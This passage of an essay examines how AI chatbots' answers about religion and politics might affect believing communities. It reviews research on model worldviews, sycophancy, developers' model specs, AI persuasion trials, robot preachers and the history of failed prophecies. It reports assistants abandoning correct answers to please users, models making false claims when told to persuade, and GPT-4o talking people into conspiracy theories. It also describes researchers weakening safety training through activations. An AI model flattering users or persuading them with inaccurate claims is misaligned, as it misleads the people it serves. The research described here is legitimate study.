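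Some of the models' sharpest disagreements were on questions that matter to religious communities, including whether morality has a source beyond human beings, whether tradition is a reliable source of knowledge, and whether prayer or ritual can change the world. A believer who dislikes one model's answer may therefore get a different one from another company's model.

The researchers used a second questionnaire to compare the eight models with 5,171 people, most of them American. As a group, the models scored below the human average on seeing the world as good, safe, enticing and alive, though one matched it on "enticing". The gap was widest for "alive", a scale that includes the statement "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose." An older model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored within the human range on that scale before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and below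 that range afterward. A result from one model doesn't establish that such training generally lowers scores on this scale.

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models questions about God and life after death from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. On a scale from −1 to +1, the models' average answer on belief in God was +0.03, compared with +0.58 for people. On life after death, the models averaged −0.73 and people +0.61. The researchers then altered the models' internal activity in two ways. The models' stated belief in God rose to +0.33 when the researchers weakened the effect of safety training, and to +0.52 when they made the models more likely to describe themselves as conscious.

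Kim and colleagues conclude that training a model not to claim a mind of its own also makes its answers less religious. If they are right, a company can shift a model's answers about God without intending to. But the exact figures deserve little weight. On a different scale, from 1 to 6, the unaltered models averaged 4.58 for belief in God, which looks fairly religious. The models were also far smaller than the ones most people use.

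Models' answers to such surveys are not very stable either. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that adding the sentence "You are a philosopher" made models more likely to answer that reality has a spiritual dimension. After long conversations between two copies of the same model, answers moved toward moral relativism and the idea that nature is conscious. A church or its critics would be mistaken to quote one of these answers as the considered judgment of a superior intelligence.

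### Sycophancy and the companies' rules

Whether a chatbot contradicts a user also depends on how its developers trained it to handle disagreement. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. It arises partly because companies train models on people's ratings of responses, and people often like agreement. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found this tendency in five AI assistants, which sometimes abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. People were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views, and they sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one.

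In a divided congregation, sycophancy could make both sides more confident. An elder who asks an AI system for help defending the founder's vision might hear that the case is strong, while a teenager who confides doubts to the same system might hear that they are well founded. Each could then cite the system against the other. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why most of the models encouraged whichever conversion the user proposed.

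The companies' published rules discourage this behavior. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says answers should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". It says that deliberately vague answers, given "to avoid controversy or to placate people", are a breach of honesty. The web edition, by Askell and Carlsmith, adds that helpfulness does not mean "pleasing the user".

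Other rules in the same document make contradiction less likely. Anthropic says "reasonable people disagree" about religion and politics, and wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It generally wants Claude not to share its opinions on political and social topics unless someone asks. Claude may also answer questions within a practice without judging the practice. For example, it can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot can predict anything, because the user can ask that separately.

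Under these rules, a model would probably handle two questions about the invented Lamp Chapel differently. If a member asks whether the founder's book copies a printer's pamphlets, the model should answer directly, since scholars can compare the texts. If the member asks whether an angel guided the founder's hand, it should present a range of views. Someone who asks only what the book teaches about marriage might never learn about the pamphlets. The response depends largely on whether the model treats a question as factual or contested, and communities often disagree about which questions are contested. For example, young-earth creationists regard the age of the earth as a religious question, while geologists regard it as settled.

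OpenAI has similar rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which the company's instructions outrank those of developers, which outrank those of users. It also describes a principle called "Seek the truth together", under which models should avoid pushing an agenda but give critical feedback where it is useful. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are user-level, so developers and users can override them.

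OpenAI leaves so much to users because, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, having models obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Anthropic likewise lets businesses that build on Claude switch off its balanced treatment of controversial topics, for instance to give students one-sided arguments for debate practice. A church can therefore instruct a mainstream model to answer from the church's point of view without having to build its own.

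Political pressure also affects how readily companies let their models take sides. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies had to adapt to the Trump administration's procurement rules, and that complaints of bias had become a serious business risk. Anthropic had just scored five companies' models on how evenly they handled opposing political requests, with results ranging from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's own model scored 94%. Anthropic has also trained Claude on statements such as "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views". A company with these incentives is unlikely to sell a chatbot that tells customers, unprompted, that their religion is mistaken.

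### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Researchers can instruct a model to argue with people, which shows what happens when an AI system does contradict a belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used a design that later experiments followed. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, such as that the US government planned the September 11 attacks. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the same model.

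The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale. Belief fell even among people who had said the theory was important to their worldview. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

The effect seems to have come mostly from the facts the model presented. In a follow-up, *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand gave the model different instructions for different groups of believers. The effect largely disappeared when the model had to argue without factual evidence, while leaving out attempts to build rapport made little difference. In another study, Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI system and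 others that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations reduced belief about equally in both groups.

These results complicate the prediction that believers will protect a belief by distrusting the source. A person can distrust an AI system and still find that it has explained the photograph or quotation that convinced them. Such explanations are most effective when the person's reasons are factual. If someone believes in the Lamp Chapel's angel because the book seems too learned for a farmer's daughter, the system can investigate that reason, but it has nothing to investigate if they believe because of an answered prayer.

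AI systems can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against it. A version without safety restrictions raised belief in the theory about as much when arguing for it as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version performed much the same. Participants rated the system more favorably when it promoted the conspiracy than when it debunked it. A later conversation that corrected the errors reversed the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced how well it persuaded people of the theory.

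A change of mind after talking to an AI system is poor evidence that the system was right. A religious leader who warns that AI systems could talk members into errors has a reasonable concern, but it applies equally to systems that defend the leader's own teaching.

### Political persuasion

The largest trial so far is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. Almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and measured on a 100-point scale how far people moved toward the position the model argued for.

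A version that combined the most persuasive settings moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. Conversation was also more persuasive than reading a single message. Among participants contacted again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. The change in conspiracy beliefs was much more durable, possibly because people keep hearing arguments about tax or immigration but seldom hear new ones about the moon landing.

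Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The most effective instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, but the models that did this also tended to make more false claims. With the most persuasive settings, nearly 30% of the claims that researchers could check were inaccurate. People who could not check the claims may have responded more to the amount of evidence than to its quality.

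In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues asked participants to talk with a model that favored one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the United States, where about 2,300 people took part before the 2024 election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In trials with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, people who had opposed the candidate the model favored moved around 10 points toward that candidate.

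The effects may have been smaller in the United States because attachments to parties are harder to change than opinions on particular policies. But Americans had also heard about Trump for years, so a chatbot had few new facts to offer them. The trial's results are consistent with both explanations. In Poland, Lin and colleagues also found that the model was much less persuasive when it could not use facts. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the right.

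These trials used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models persuaded people more, though training smaller models to persuade could close much of the gap. Their results suggest that a company, a government or a religious movement would not need the most advanced system to change many people's opinions.

### Do people call an AI system biased when it disagrees?

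Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Participants discussed political topics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their views. They rated the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and the ones that disagreed as highly biased. Both kinds presented facts selectively, so people mainly noticed bias when it went against their own views.

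People who talked to a disagreeable chatbot became less extreme and less certain in their views, even though they considered it biased, while agreeable chatbots made people more extreme and more certain. But when people could choose, they preferred the agreeable ones. The freedom to switch chatbots may be the most important difference between ordinary life and an experiment, in which a researcher can assign someone to a chatbot that contradicts them.

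People sometimes see political bias in AI responses even when it favors their own side. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge the political slant of responses from 24 models. Republicans saw a stronger slant to the left than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in many of the responses. People perceived less slant when the researchers instructed the models to be neutral. So when a conservative church complains that a chatbot is biased, its leaders may have noticed a real slant, and not every such complaint is just a reaction to having their beliefs challenged.

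### What the trials leave out

The persuasion trials tested individuals at a screen, usually for a few minutes, and most were paid. No spouse, pastor or union official joined the conversation, and nobody lost a friend or a job for reporting a change of mind. A member of the Lamp Chapel who came to doubt the book would see the rest of the congregation on Sunday. Other members might offer replies that the AI system had not addressed, or make it clear that doubt was unwelcome. Even a trial that follows people for two months can miss the effect of such responses if participants never discuss the conversation with anyone.

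The choice of beliefs also limits what the trials can show. A conspiracy theory may matter a great deal to one person without supporting any school, marriage rule or priesthood. Most of the 707 issues in the British trial were policy questions, which political communities can usually argue about without breaking up. This research has hardly covered religious belief. Israelsen and colleagues did look for persuasive techniques in 28 of the models' responses about conversion, and found at least mild examples in all of them, most often appeals to the user's existing values and commitments. They did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

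A small change in the average could still matter to a community. Suppose eight-minute conversations lead 5% of a congregation to give up its foundational belief. The other 95% might never notice, or the 5% might include people the congregation depends on, such as its treasurer and Sunday-school teachers. If a trial reports only averages across individuals, readers can't tell which of these happened.

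### Robot preachers

*Exposure to robot preachers undermines religious commitment* (2023), by Joshua Conrad Jackson, Kai Chi Yam and colleagues, reports research on machines in places of worship. The first study surveyed 398 visitors to Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where an android called Mindar delivers sermons. Some visitors had heard Mindar and others a human priest. Visitors found the robot less credible, and those who had heard it gave less money to the temple. Visitors were not randomly assigned to a preacher, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how many had come out of curiosity.

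In the second study, the researchers dealt with this problem by randomly assigning 239 people at a Taoist temple in Singapore to hear a sermon from either a priest or a small humanoid robot called Pepper. The robot's listeners again found the preacher less credible and donated less, and they were less willing to pass on the message. In a third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon attributed to either a human preacher or an AI system. Readers found it less credible when they thought an AI system had written it, apparently because they doubted that a machine could think and feel as a person does.

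This looks inconsistent with the finding that conspiracy believers responded equally to an AI system and a supposed human expert. The difference may be that people want different things from a preacher than from an expert. An explanation of how steel weakens in a fire is equally useful whoever gives it, but a sermon is partly a display of the preacher's own faith, and listeners don't think a robot has any. If so, an AI system could still persuade people about history even if it preaches poorly.

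The robots lost credibility even though they taught roughly what a priest would have taught and never contradicted their listeners' religion. A robot that told the Lamp Chapel its founder had copied from a printer might lose even more credibility, unless it also showed the congregation the pamphlets.

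## What happened to groups whose prophecies failed

Unlike the researchers who ran the persuasion trials, those who study failed prophecy have followed whole groups, sometimes for years, and watched members explain the same disappointment to each other. Later research gives little support to the idea, popularized by the most famous of these studies, that believers grow more fervent when a prophecy fails. Some groups collapsed, others went quiet for a while and carried on, and one small group turned its failed prophecy into a doctrine that a church with millions of members now teaches.

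### The flood of December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by moving her hand as she wrote. In 1954 they told her that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue believers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State's health center, and his wife Lillian. Three psychologists read about the prophecy in a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

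Festinger, Riecken and Schachter (1956), in *When Prophecy Fails*, reported that the group had shown little interest in recruits before the date. When no saucer came, Martin announced a new message early on December 21. The group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had refused most interviews now telephoned reporters, and on Christmas Eve they sang carols and waited for the saucers again. The psychologists argued that the believers had given up too much to admit a mistake, and that each new convert would reassure them that they were right. They expected this response only under five conditions:

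- members hold the belief with deep conviction, and it affects how they act;
- they have taken steps because of it that are hard to undo;
- the prediction is specific enough to fail clearly;
- members have undeniable evidence that it failed;
- they have the support of other believers.

### What the archives show

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) disputes most of this account, using Festinger's newly unsealed papers and 1950s UFO magazines. Martin and the Laugheads had been recruiting for months. In the spring of 1954 Martin's messages told her to look for followers, and later ones told Lillian Laughead to write to every flying saucer club she could reach. A magazine printed Charles Laughead's warning in September, although the psychologists wrote that apparently nobody had published it. On December 18 Riecken noted that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

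The psychologists also described two similar visits in opposite ways. In early December a salesman came to sell Martin a cemetery plot, and she and a friend spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On December 18 she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half. The book presents the first visit as part of a quiet period and the second as a sign of growing zeal, on the grounds that by then the saucers had failed to arrive when first predicted.

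The group broke up soon after the predicted date. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting and nobody in charge. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up. She later taught new followers under the name Sister Thedra, and they compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defense of the flood prophecy or the message that explained its failure.

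The researchers had also interfered. Members called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as a spiritual authority. On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead followed him and said at length that he had sacrificed too much to doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin was visibly cheered and wrote the message about the canceled flood. Another observer, Liz Williams, invented a dream about a flood to impress the Laugheads, faked messages from space, and told a psychologist who had come to check on the Laugheads' children to stop investigating.

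Kelly's case is strongest on recruiting, where the researchers' own notes contradict their book, and weaker on what people privately believed. The real names of most members are unknown, and Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted, so he infers their loss of interest from what they stopped writing about. Riecken cannot have caused all of the reinterpretation, since Martin had offered one explanation before Riecken mocked it.

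In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas says that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting and should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened after the failure. Kelly had already argued that general belief in UFOs doesn't count, because Festinger's team treated the Millerites as refuted only about their date, not about Christianity. The disagreement depends on which belief was foundational. The belief in the flood did not last, but Martin believed for the rest of her life that space beings spoke through her, even though she lost nearly everyone who had shared that belief.

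Supporters of dissonance theory make a different objection. In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones point out that the theory never predicted that belief would always intensify or that the effect would last. This is a weaker defense of the book, which describes the faith of Martin and the Laugheads as "firm, unshaken and lasting". A contributor to LessWrong's *debunking when prophecy fails* adds that, if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues fit their own theory fairly well, because they won converts to their prediction after it failed.

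### Two groups in fallout shelters

Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden looked for the same effect in a Pentecostal group they called the Church of the True Word (*Prophecy Fails Again*, 1962). Its prophet expected a nuclear attack, and 135 members went into fallout shelters. Of these, 103 stayed underground for 42 days, until the prophet told them to come out. In interviews afterward, members said God had been testing them and using them to warn an apathetic world. They still thought war was close, but they did not try to recruit, though they had many chances. Kelly cites the study as having found neither lasting conviction nor recruiting, but *When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) summarizes it as showing firm belief without recruiting.

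Balch and his coauthors observed a failed prophecy as it happened, which researchers rarely get to do. They studied a small sect in Missoula, Montana, that had split from the Bahá'í Faith, a religion that began in nineteenth-century Iran. Its leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, said that an angel had visited him in prison, where he was serving time for a sexual offense against a 15-year-old patient. He taught that a nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on April 29, 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. The researchers attended meetings openly for a month beforehand, sat in three of the shelters on the day, and interviewed 41 followers over the next six months.

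The sect met all five of Festinger's conditions, and it had always recruited eagerly. Yet hardly anyone in the largest shelter mentioned the prophecy when the predicted hour passed. Some people left quietly, and a group went out to dinner and made small talk. Jensen moved the date to May 7, then said that Noah had also needed several tries, then reported that the Soviet Union had launched an armed satellite at exactly the predicted moment. Followers liked the comparison with Noah but doubted the satellite. At the first meeting after the failure, Jensen brought a box of books and urged everyone to teach as never before, but nobody took a book.

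About 80 people came to the feast on the eve of the expected war. Attendance fell to 36 in mid-May and 11 in late September. But many who stayed away still believed. After six months the researchers found only four people in Missoula who had given up their belief in Jensen. In the other states nearly everyone had given it up, including the entire Arkansas group.

Balch and colleagues thought the difference between groups depended less on psychology than on circumstances. The True Word shelters had an intercom, so leaders could answer doubts as they arose, and members then faced the press together. Martin's closest followers were in one house, while Jensen's were scattered with no plan for staying in touch, and those in Missoula did not meet again for over two weeks. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers based it on only three groups after seeing the results, and their information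 about Martin's group came from *When Prophecy Fails*.

### Twenty dates in fifteen years

Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, went on to set more dates, making twenty predictions by 1995. In 1986 Jensen expected Halley's comet to hit the earth. In the 1990s Chase mostly predicted that terrorists would destroy New York with a nuclear bomb. For *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (1997), Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues returned repeatedly to see how members coped.

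The two leaders behaved much as Festinger would have expected. After each failure they sent out press releases, gave interviews and urged members to recruit. They said that the event had happened spiritually, that another event had fulfilled the prediction, that they had miscalculated, that God had granted a reprieve, or that the date had been a test. They also said that prophecies came from God but that their own predictions could be wrong. When a conventional bomb damaged the World Trade Center three months after one of his dates, Chase found a verse in Daniel that mentions "a season" and counted it as three months.

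By 1986 ordinary members were preparing their excuses before the predicted date arrived, saying that the comet might be a test or that Jensen was only a man. They built no shelters, and the morning after the date they went to work. Members who had been through the failures of the 1980s were the least likely to take later predictions seriously. "I think we're immune to it now," a former vice president of the sect's governing council said. The group still had more than 60 members in Montana in 1994, and its daily life had come to center on committees, a television show and a choir. Some members left in the 1990s, but according to the researchers they left over doctrinal disputes and a governing council that meddled in their private lives.

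### Jehovah's Witnesses

The Jehovah's Witnesses, a large organization, have repeatedly revised their expectations for particular years. Their leaders have based these expectations on biblical chronology since the nineteenth century.

| Year | Expectation | What leaders taught or did afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Human governments would come to an end | Christ had begun to rule invisibly in heaven |
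| 1918 | God would destroy the churches | Christ had begun to judge his followers, also invisibly |
| 1925 | Abraham, Isaac and Jacob would return to life on earth | They gave up the date |
| 1975 | Human history would reach 6,000 years, and many members expected Armageddon | They told disappointed members to adjust their thinking, and in 1980 acknowledged that the movement's own publications had raised hopes |

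Joseph Zygmunt's *Prophetic Failure and Chiliastic Identity* (1970) traced the history of Jehovah's Witnesses through their earlier prophesied dates, and Richard Singelenberg (1989) studied the effect of 1975 on Witnesses in the Netherlands. According to Kelly's summary, both found that failure reduced recruiting. The damage after 1975 did not last, though. The movement's yearbooks show that the number of active preachers worldwide fell by about 1% in 1977 and again in 1978, then rose, and it is now more than eight million. These are net figures, so they would not show whether many disappointed members left if enough new ones replaced them.

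The movement also taught for decades that the generation alive in 1914 would see the end. This prediction gave no specific date, but it became harder to defend as members of that generation died, and leaders revised it in 1995.

In *How Prophecy Succeeds*, Chryssides (2010) argues that Jehovah's Witnesses use prophecy more to find God's plan in history than to foretell events, so they don't share Festinger's idea of prophecy as a prediction that can fail. He also argues that most of their changes came from new views of biblical chronology, not from failed predictions. The two causes are hard to separate, since a missed date is an obvious reason to re-examine the chronology. But his argument helps explain why members could accept a new calculation without feeling that their religion had failed.

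### Do most groups survive?

For years, scholars of new religions thought that groups generally survive failed prophecy. Melton wrote that hard times "tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups". He drew on Zygmunt, who had described three ways to recover. A group can admit it got the date wrong, blame someone for interfering, or say the event did happen, at least in part. Melton thought the last of these was the usual result in the long run. One of his examples is the Universal Link, a network of spiritualists who expected a visible nuclear event to reveal a cosmic being by Christmas 1967. A year later, a member in Michigan wrote that a great outpouring of spiritual energy had already begun. Lorne Dawson came to a similar conclusion in a 1999 review, although he thought Festinger had overemphasized recruiting.

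Kelly (2023) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that the most common outcome is that the group dissolves, and that other scholars missed this because of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted long enough for someone to study them. Suppose prophecies fail in 100 groups and 20 of the groups survive. Years later, a researcher can trace 90% of the survivors, which still have buildings and newsletters, but only 10% of the groups that dissolved. The researcher finds 18 survivors and 8 dissolved groups, and concludes that 69% of groups survive when the true figure is 20%.

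Kelly also went back to the cases that Melton and Dawson had cited. He found that two of Melton's five examples of survival had disintegrated immediately, one had lost many members, and nobody could verify the fate of another. Both Melton and Dawson had counted Martin's group as a survivor. Dawson had also counted the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, a Canadian group that no longer existed, according to his own source.

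The recount undermines the old consensus, but it does not show how much harm a failed prophecy does, because many new groups are short-lived anyway. Local flying saucer clubs in the 1950s sometimes lasted only a few months, often because members quarreled. To measure the effect of a failed date, researchers would have to follow groups from before the date and compare them with similar groups that had not set one. Researchers were with Martin's group and Jensen's before their dates passed, and only Jensen's survived.

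Kelly also found, perhaps more usefully for forecasting, that groups that take their prophecies from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, fare better than those that rely on a leader's private revelations or claims to divinity. This is probably because a failed calculation discredits only the person who made it, so members can keep the Bible and look for the error. Members have less to fall back on if the prophet's own visions are their only source. Jensen's followers had both kinds of source. When his date failed, many in Missoula turned back to the basic Bahá'í teachings, which were over a century old and which they said they had neglected.

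### From the Millerites to Seventh-day Adventism

William Miller, a Baptist farmer in New York State, based his prophecy on a verse in the Book of Daniel that says the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. He took each day as a year, started from a Persian decree of 457 BC, and understood the cleansing as Christ's return to purify the earth. Because there was no year zero, the count ends in 1844, and Miller expected the return by March of that year. When Christ did not return by then, a follower named Samuel Snow moved the date to October 22, the Day of Atonement by one Jewish calendar. Tens of thousands expected Christ that day, and some had left their crops in the fields.

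The morning after October 22, a farmer named Hiram Edson became convinced that the sanctuary in the verse was in heaven, and that Christ had entered its innermost room on that date to begin the last stage of his work. Edson's friend O. R. L. Crosier worked out the biblical argument and published it. Their interpretation kept the date and the arithmetic and changed only the event. Most leading Millerites rejected it. Miller himself admitted an error in the date and went on expecting Christ's return until he died in 1849. Other followers returned to their old churches or joined the Shakers.

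The small circle that accepted Edson's explanation made little effort to recruit at first, because many of them believed that God had closed the door of salvation in October 1844 to everyone who had rejected the message. They gave up this idea over the next several years, adopted Saturday as the Sabbath, and came to regard a young member, Ellen White, as a prophet. In 1863 they organized the Seventh-day Adventist Church with about 3,500 members, and it now has more than 20 million.

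Festinger and colleagues wrote that Miller's movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton disputes this, pointing to several million present-day Millerites. But nearly all of these Adventists trace their faith to later converts. Their numbers show that the new doctrine attracted people, but are weak evidence of how many of those who waited on October 22 kept their faith.

### Lubavitch Hasidim after 1994

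Chabad-Lubavitch is a Hasidic movement within Orthodox Judaism. By the early 1990s, many of its members believed that their leader, Rabbi Menachem Mendel Schneerson of Brooklyn, was the Messiah. He never plainly claimed this, but he taught that the redemption was about to arrive, and in 1991 he told followers to do all they could to bring it about. In 1992, a stroke left him unable to speak. Followers sang to him as their king Messiah, and some explained his illness as suffering foretold in scripture. He died in June 1994.

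Schneerson's death did not settle whether he was the Messiah as clearly as a missed date would have settled a prophecy, because Jewish sources allow more than one reading. Maimonides, the medieval authority on Jewish law, wrote that a candidate who fails or is killed is not the promised Messiah, but a passage in the Talmud raises the possibility of a Messiah from among the dead. Simon Dein, who did fieldwork among Lubavitchers in London, found members saying that their generation had not deserved the redemption, that Schneerson would rise again, or that he was still present but hidden.

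Members disagreed over the question, but the movement stayed together. Some still proclaim Schneerson the Messiah in prayers and on banners. Others honor him as a great teacher and find the claim embarrassing. The movement's central organization has distanced itself from the claim. In 1996 the Rabbinical Council of America, an association of Orthodox rabbis, declared that Judaism has no place for a Messiah who dies and rises before finishing his work.

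Chabad grew after Schneerson's death, although nobody succeeded him. He had sent married couples to run centers around the world, and the number of couples has risen from over a thousand when he died to more than five thousand. They can offer Sabbath meals and Hebrew lessons whether or not they believe he is the Messiah, and members still consult his letters and watch recordings of his talks. Chabad's growth is good evidence that the organization survived, but it does not show how many members still believe he is the Messiah.

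### QAnon after January 2021

QAnon began in October 2017, when an anonymous writer called Q posted on an internet forum that Hillary Clinton's arrest was imminent. Followers came to believe that Donald Trump was fighting a secret ring of Satan-worshipping child abusers and would soon order mass arrests. Some followers joined the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Many expected the arrests by January 20, but Joe Biden became president that day and the arrests had not happened. Some followers said online that they had been fools, and others moved the date to March 4.

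National surveys found no collapse in belief in QAnon. In an NPR/Ipsos poll in December 2020, 17% of Americans said it was true that Satan-worshipping elites who run a child sex ring were trying to control politics and the media. The Public Religion Research Institute used a different measure, based on three statements about the ring, a coming "storm" and the possible need for violence. It classed 14% of Americans as believers in March 2021 and 23% in 2023.

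These surveys do not follow the same people over time, so they cannot show that disappointed followers kept believing. Old followers may have left while others picked up the story of the ring from friends or politicians. The institute's statements did not mention Q or any date, so someone could agree with them without having expected anything on January 20. The idea of a hidden ring of abusers has probably fared better than the movement that predicted the ring's arrest. When surveys asked about QAnon by name, Adam Enders, Joseph Uscinski and colleagues found little support for it and not much change over time (*Who Supports QAnon?*, 2022).

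### From a missed date to an AI system's answer

Members who ask an AI system about their beliefs usually do so alone and on different days, and their leaders may not know that anyone has asked. They resemble Jensen's scattered followers more than the people in the True Word shelters, who all heard the same explanation over an intercom. A community that promptly discusses the AI's answer as a group may therefore lose fewer people than one whose leaders wait, even if its explanation is no better.

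Believers may also get used to AI systems that contradict their church, as Jensen's followers got used to failed dates. But each date was over by the next morning, while an AI system can keep answering questions, including questions about the excuse. In 1980 a doubter in Missoula had no easy way to find out whether the Soviet Union had launched an armed satellite at 5:55 p.m., whereas a doubter today could ask an AI system within a minute. That would make checkable excuses riskier for leaders and might push them toward ones that nobody can check, such as a test of faith.

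People also face no deadline for responding to an AI system's answer. Jensen's followers had built shelters and run up debts for one particular afternoon, and when it passed they were exhausted as well as disappointed. Someone who has given forty years to a church or a party has committed far more, but can put off deciding what to make of the answer indefinitely. A community of such people may become less enthusiastic without showing any crisis.

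A widely accepted authority also might not protect a community as it protected the Adventists. When Miller's prediction failed, his followers could blame his arithmetic and keep their faith in the Book of Daniel. If an AI system traces a third of the Lamp Chapel's founding book to a printer's pamphlets, that casts doubt on the book itself. Members would then need something older or broader to rely on, such as the Christianity they share with their neighbors.

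Most of the groups that researchers watched closely were also small, new and American. They had no pension funds, universities or courts, which can keep people in a church, a profession or a ruling party after they stop believing its teachings. The Jehovah's Witnesses of 1975 come closest to an established institution, and the failed prophecy set them back a few years.

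## Rejection, by discrediting the system, shutting it out or building another

When an AI system's answer, rather than a failed prophecy, contradicts a belief, leaders can deny that a machine has any authority on the subject, keep members from using the system, or offer them another system with more welcome answers. The belief survives unchanged in each case, but the drawbacks for the community differ.

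### Denying that a machine can rule

The elders of the Lamp Chapel gave two reasons for ignoring the AI system. The first, "Unbelievers built it," is a charge of bias, which people can test and which might not apply to another system. The second, "No machine can detect an angel," would apply to any machine, even one that never made a mistake.

Religious authorities often mix objections to an AI's accuracy with objections to its authority. A rabbi writing for Chabad's website, in *Can AI Replace Rabbis*, separates them. He complains of errors and biased programming, then argues that even an AI without these faults could not decide a question of halacha, or Jewish law, because a rabbi must have apprenticed with an experienced rabbi and watched him decide real cases. Rabbis in the Talmud called a person who had studied without such an apprenticeship an ignoramus or a boor, so a machine would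 not qualify by having read more books than any human. He adds that a rabbi who approaches a real case with humility can count on help from heaven, which nobody has promised to an algorithm. *AI Paskening Halacha* bases a similar conclusion on the Torah's instruction to bring questions to the judges living "in your days".

In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, ‘Ayyad, makes a related case about the fatwa, a qualified scholar's ruling on Islamic law. He distinguishes generating an answer from having the authority to rule. A mufti bears religious responsibility for a ruling and has to understand the person asking. A question about whether a divorce is valid may follow years of quarrels and money trouble, and the couple may need a mediator before a ruling. ‘Ayyad approves of Muslims using AI to find, translate and summarize texts. Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings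 on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* likewise holds that AI may support a mufti but never act as one.

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Three months earlier he had urged priests in Rome not to prepare homilies with AI, because "to give a true homily is to share faith", according to Catholic Review's *Pope Leo XIV tells priests not to use AI to write homilies*. Listeners in the robot-preacher studies seem to have felt something similar. In a 2019 statement of principles, American evangelical leaders wrote that God will judge people for what they do with their tools, so people cannot hand their moral responsibility to a machine. Hinduism has no central body to issue such a statement, but the Mundaka Upanishad, an ancient scripture, sends the seeker to a teacher who knows the scriptures and is also established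 in Brahman, the ultimate reality. Even if an AI system knew the scriptures better than any guru, a Hindu could still say that it has not realized Brahman.

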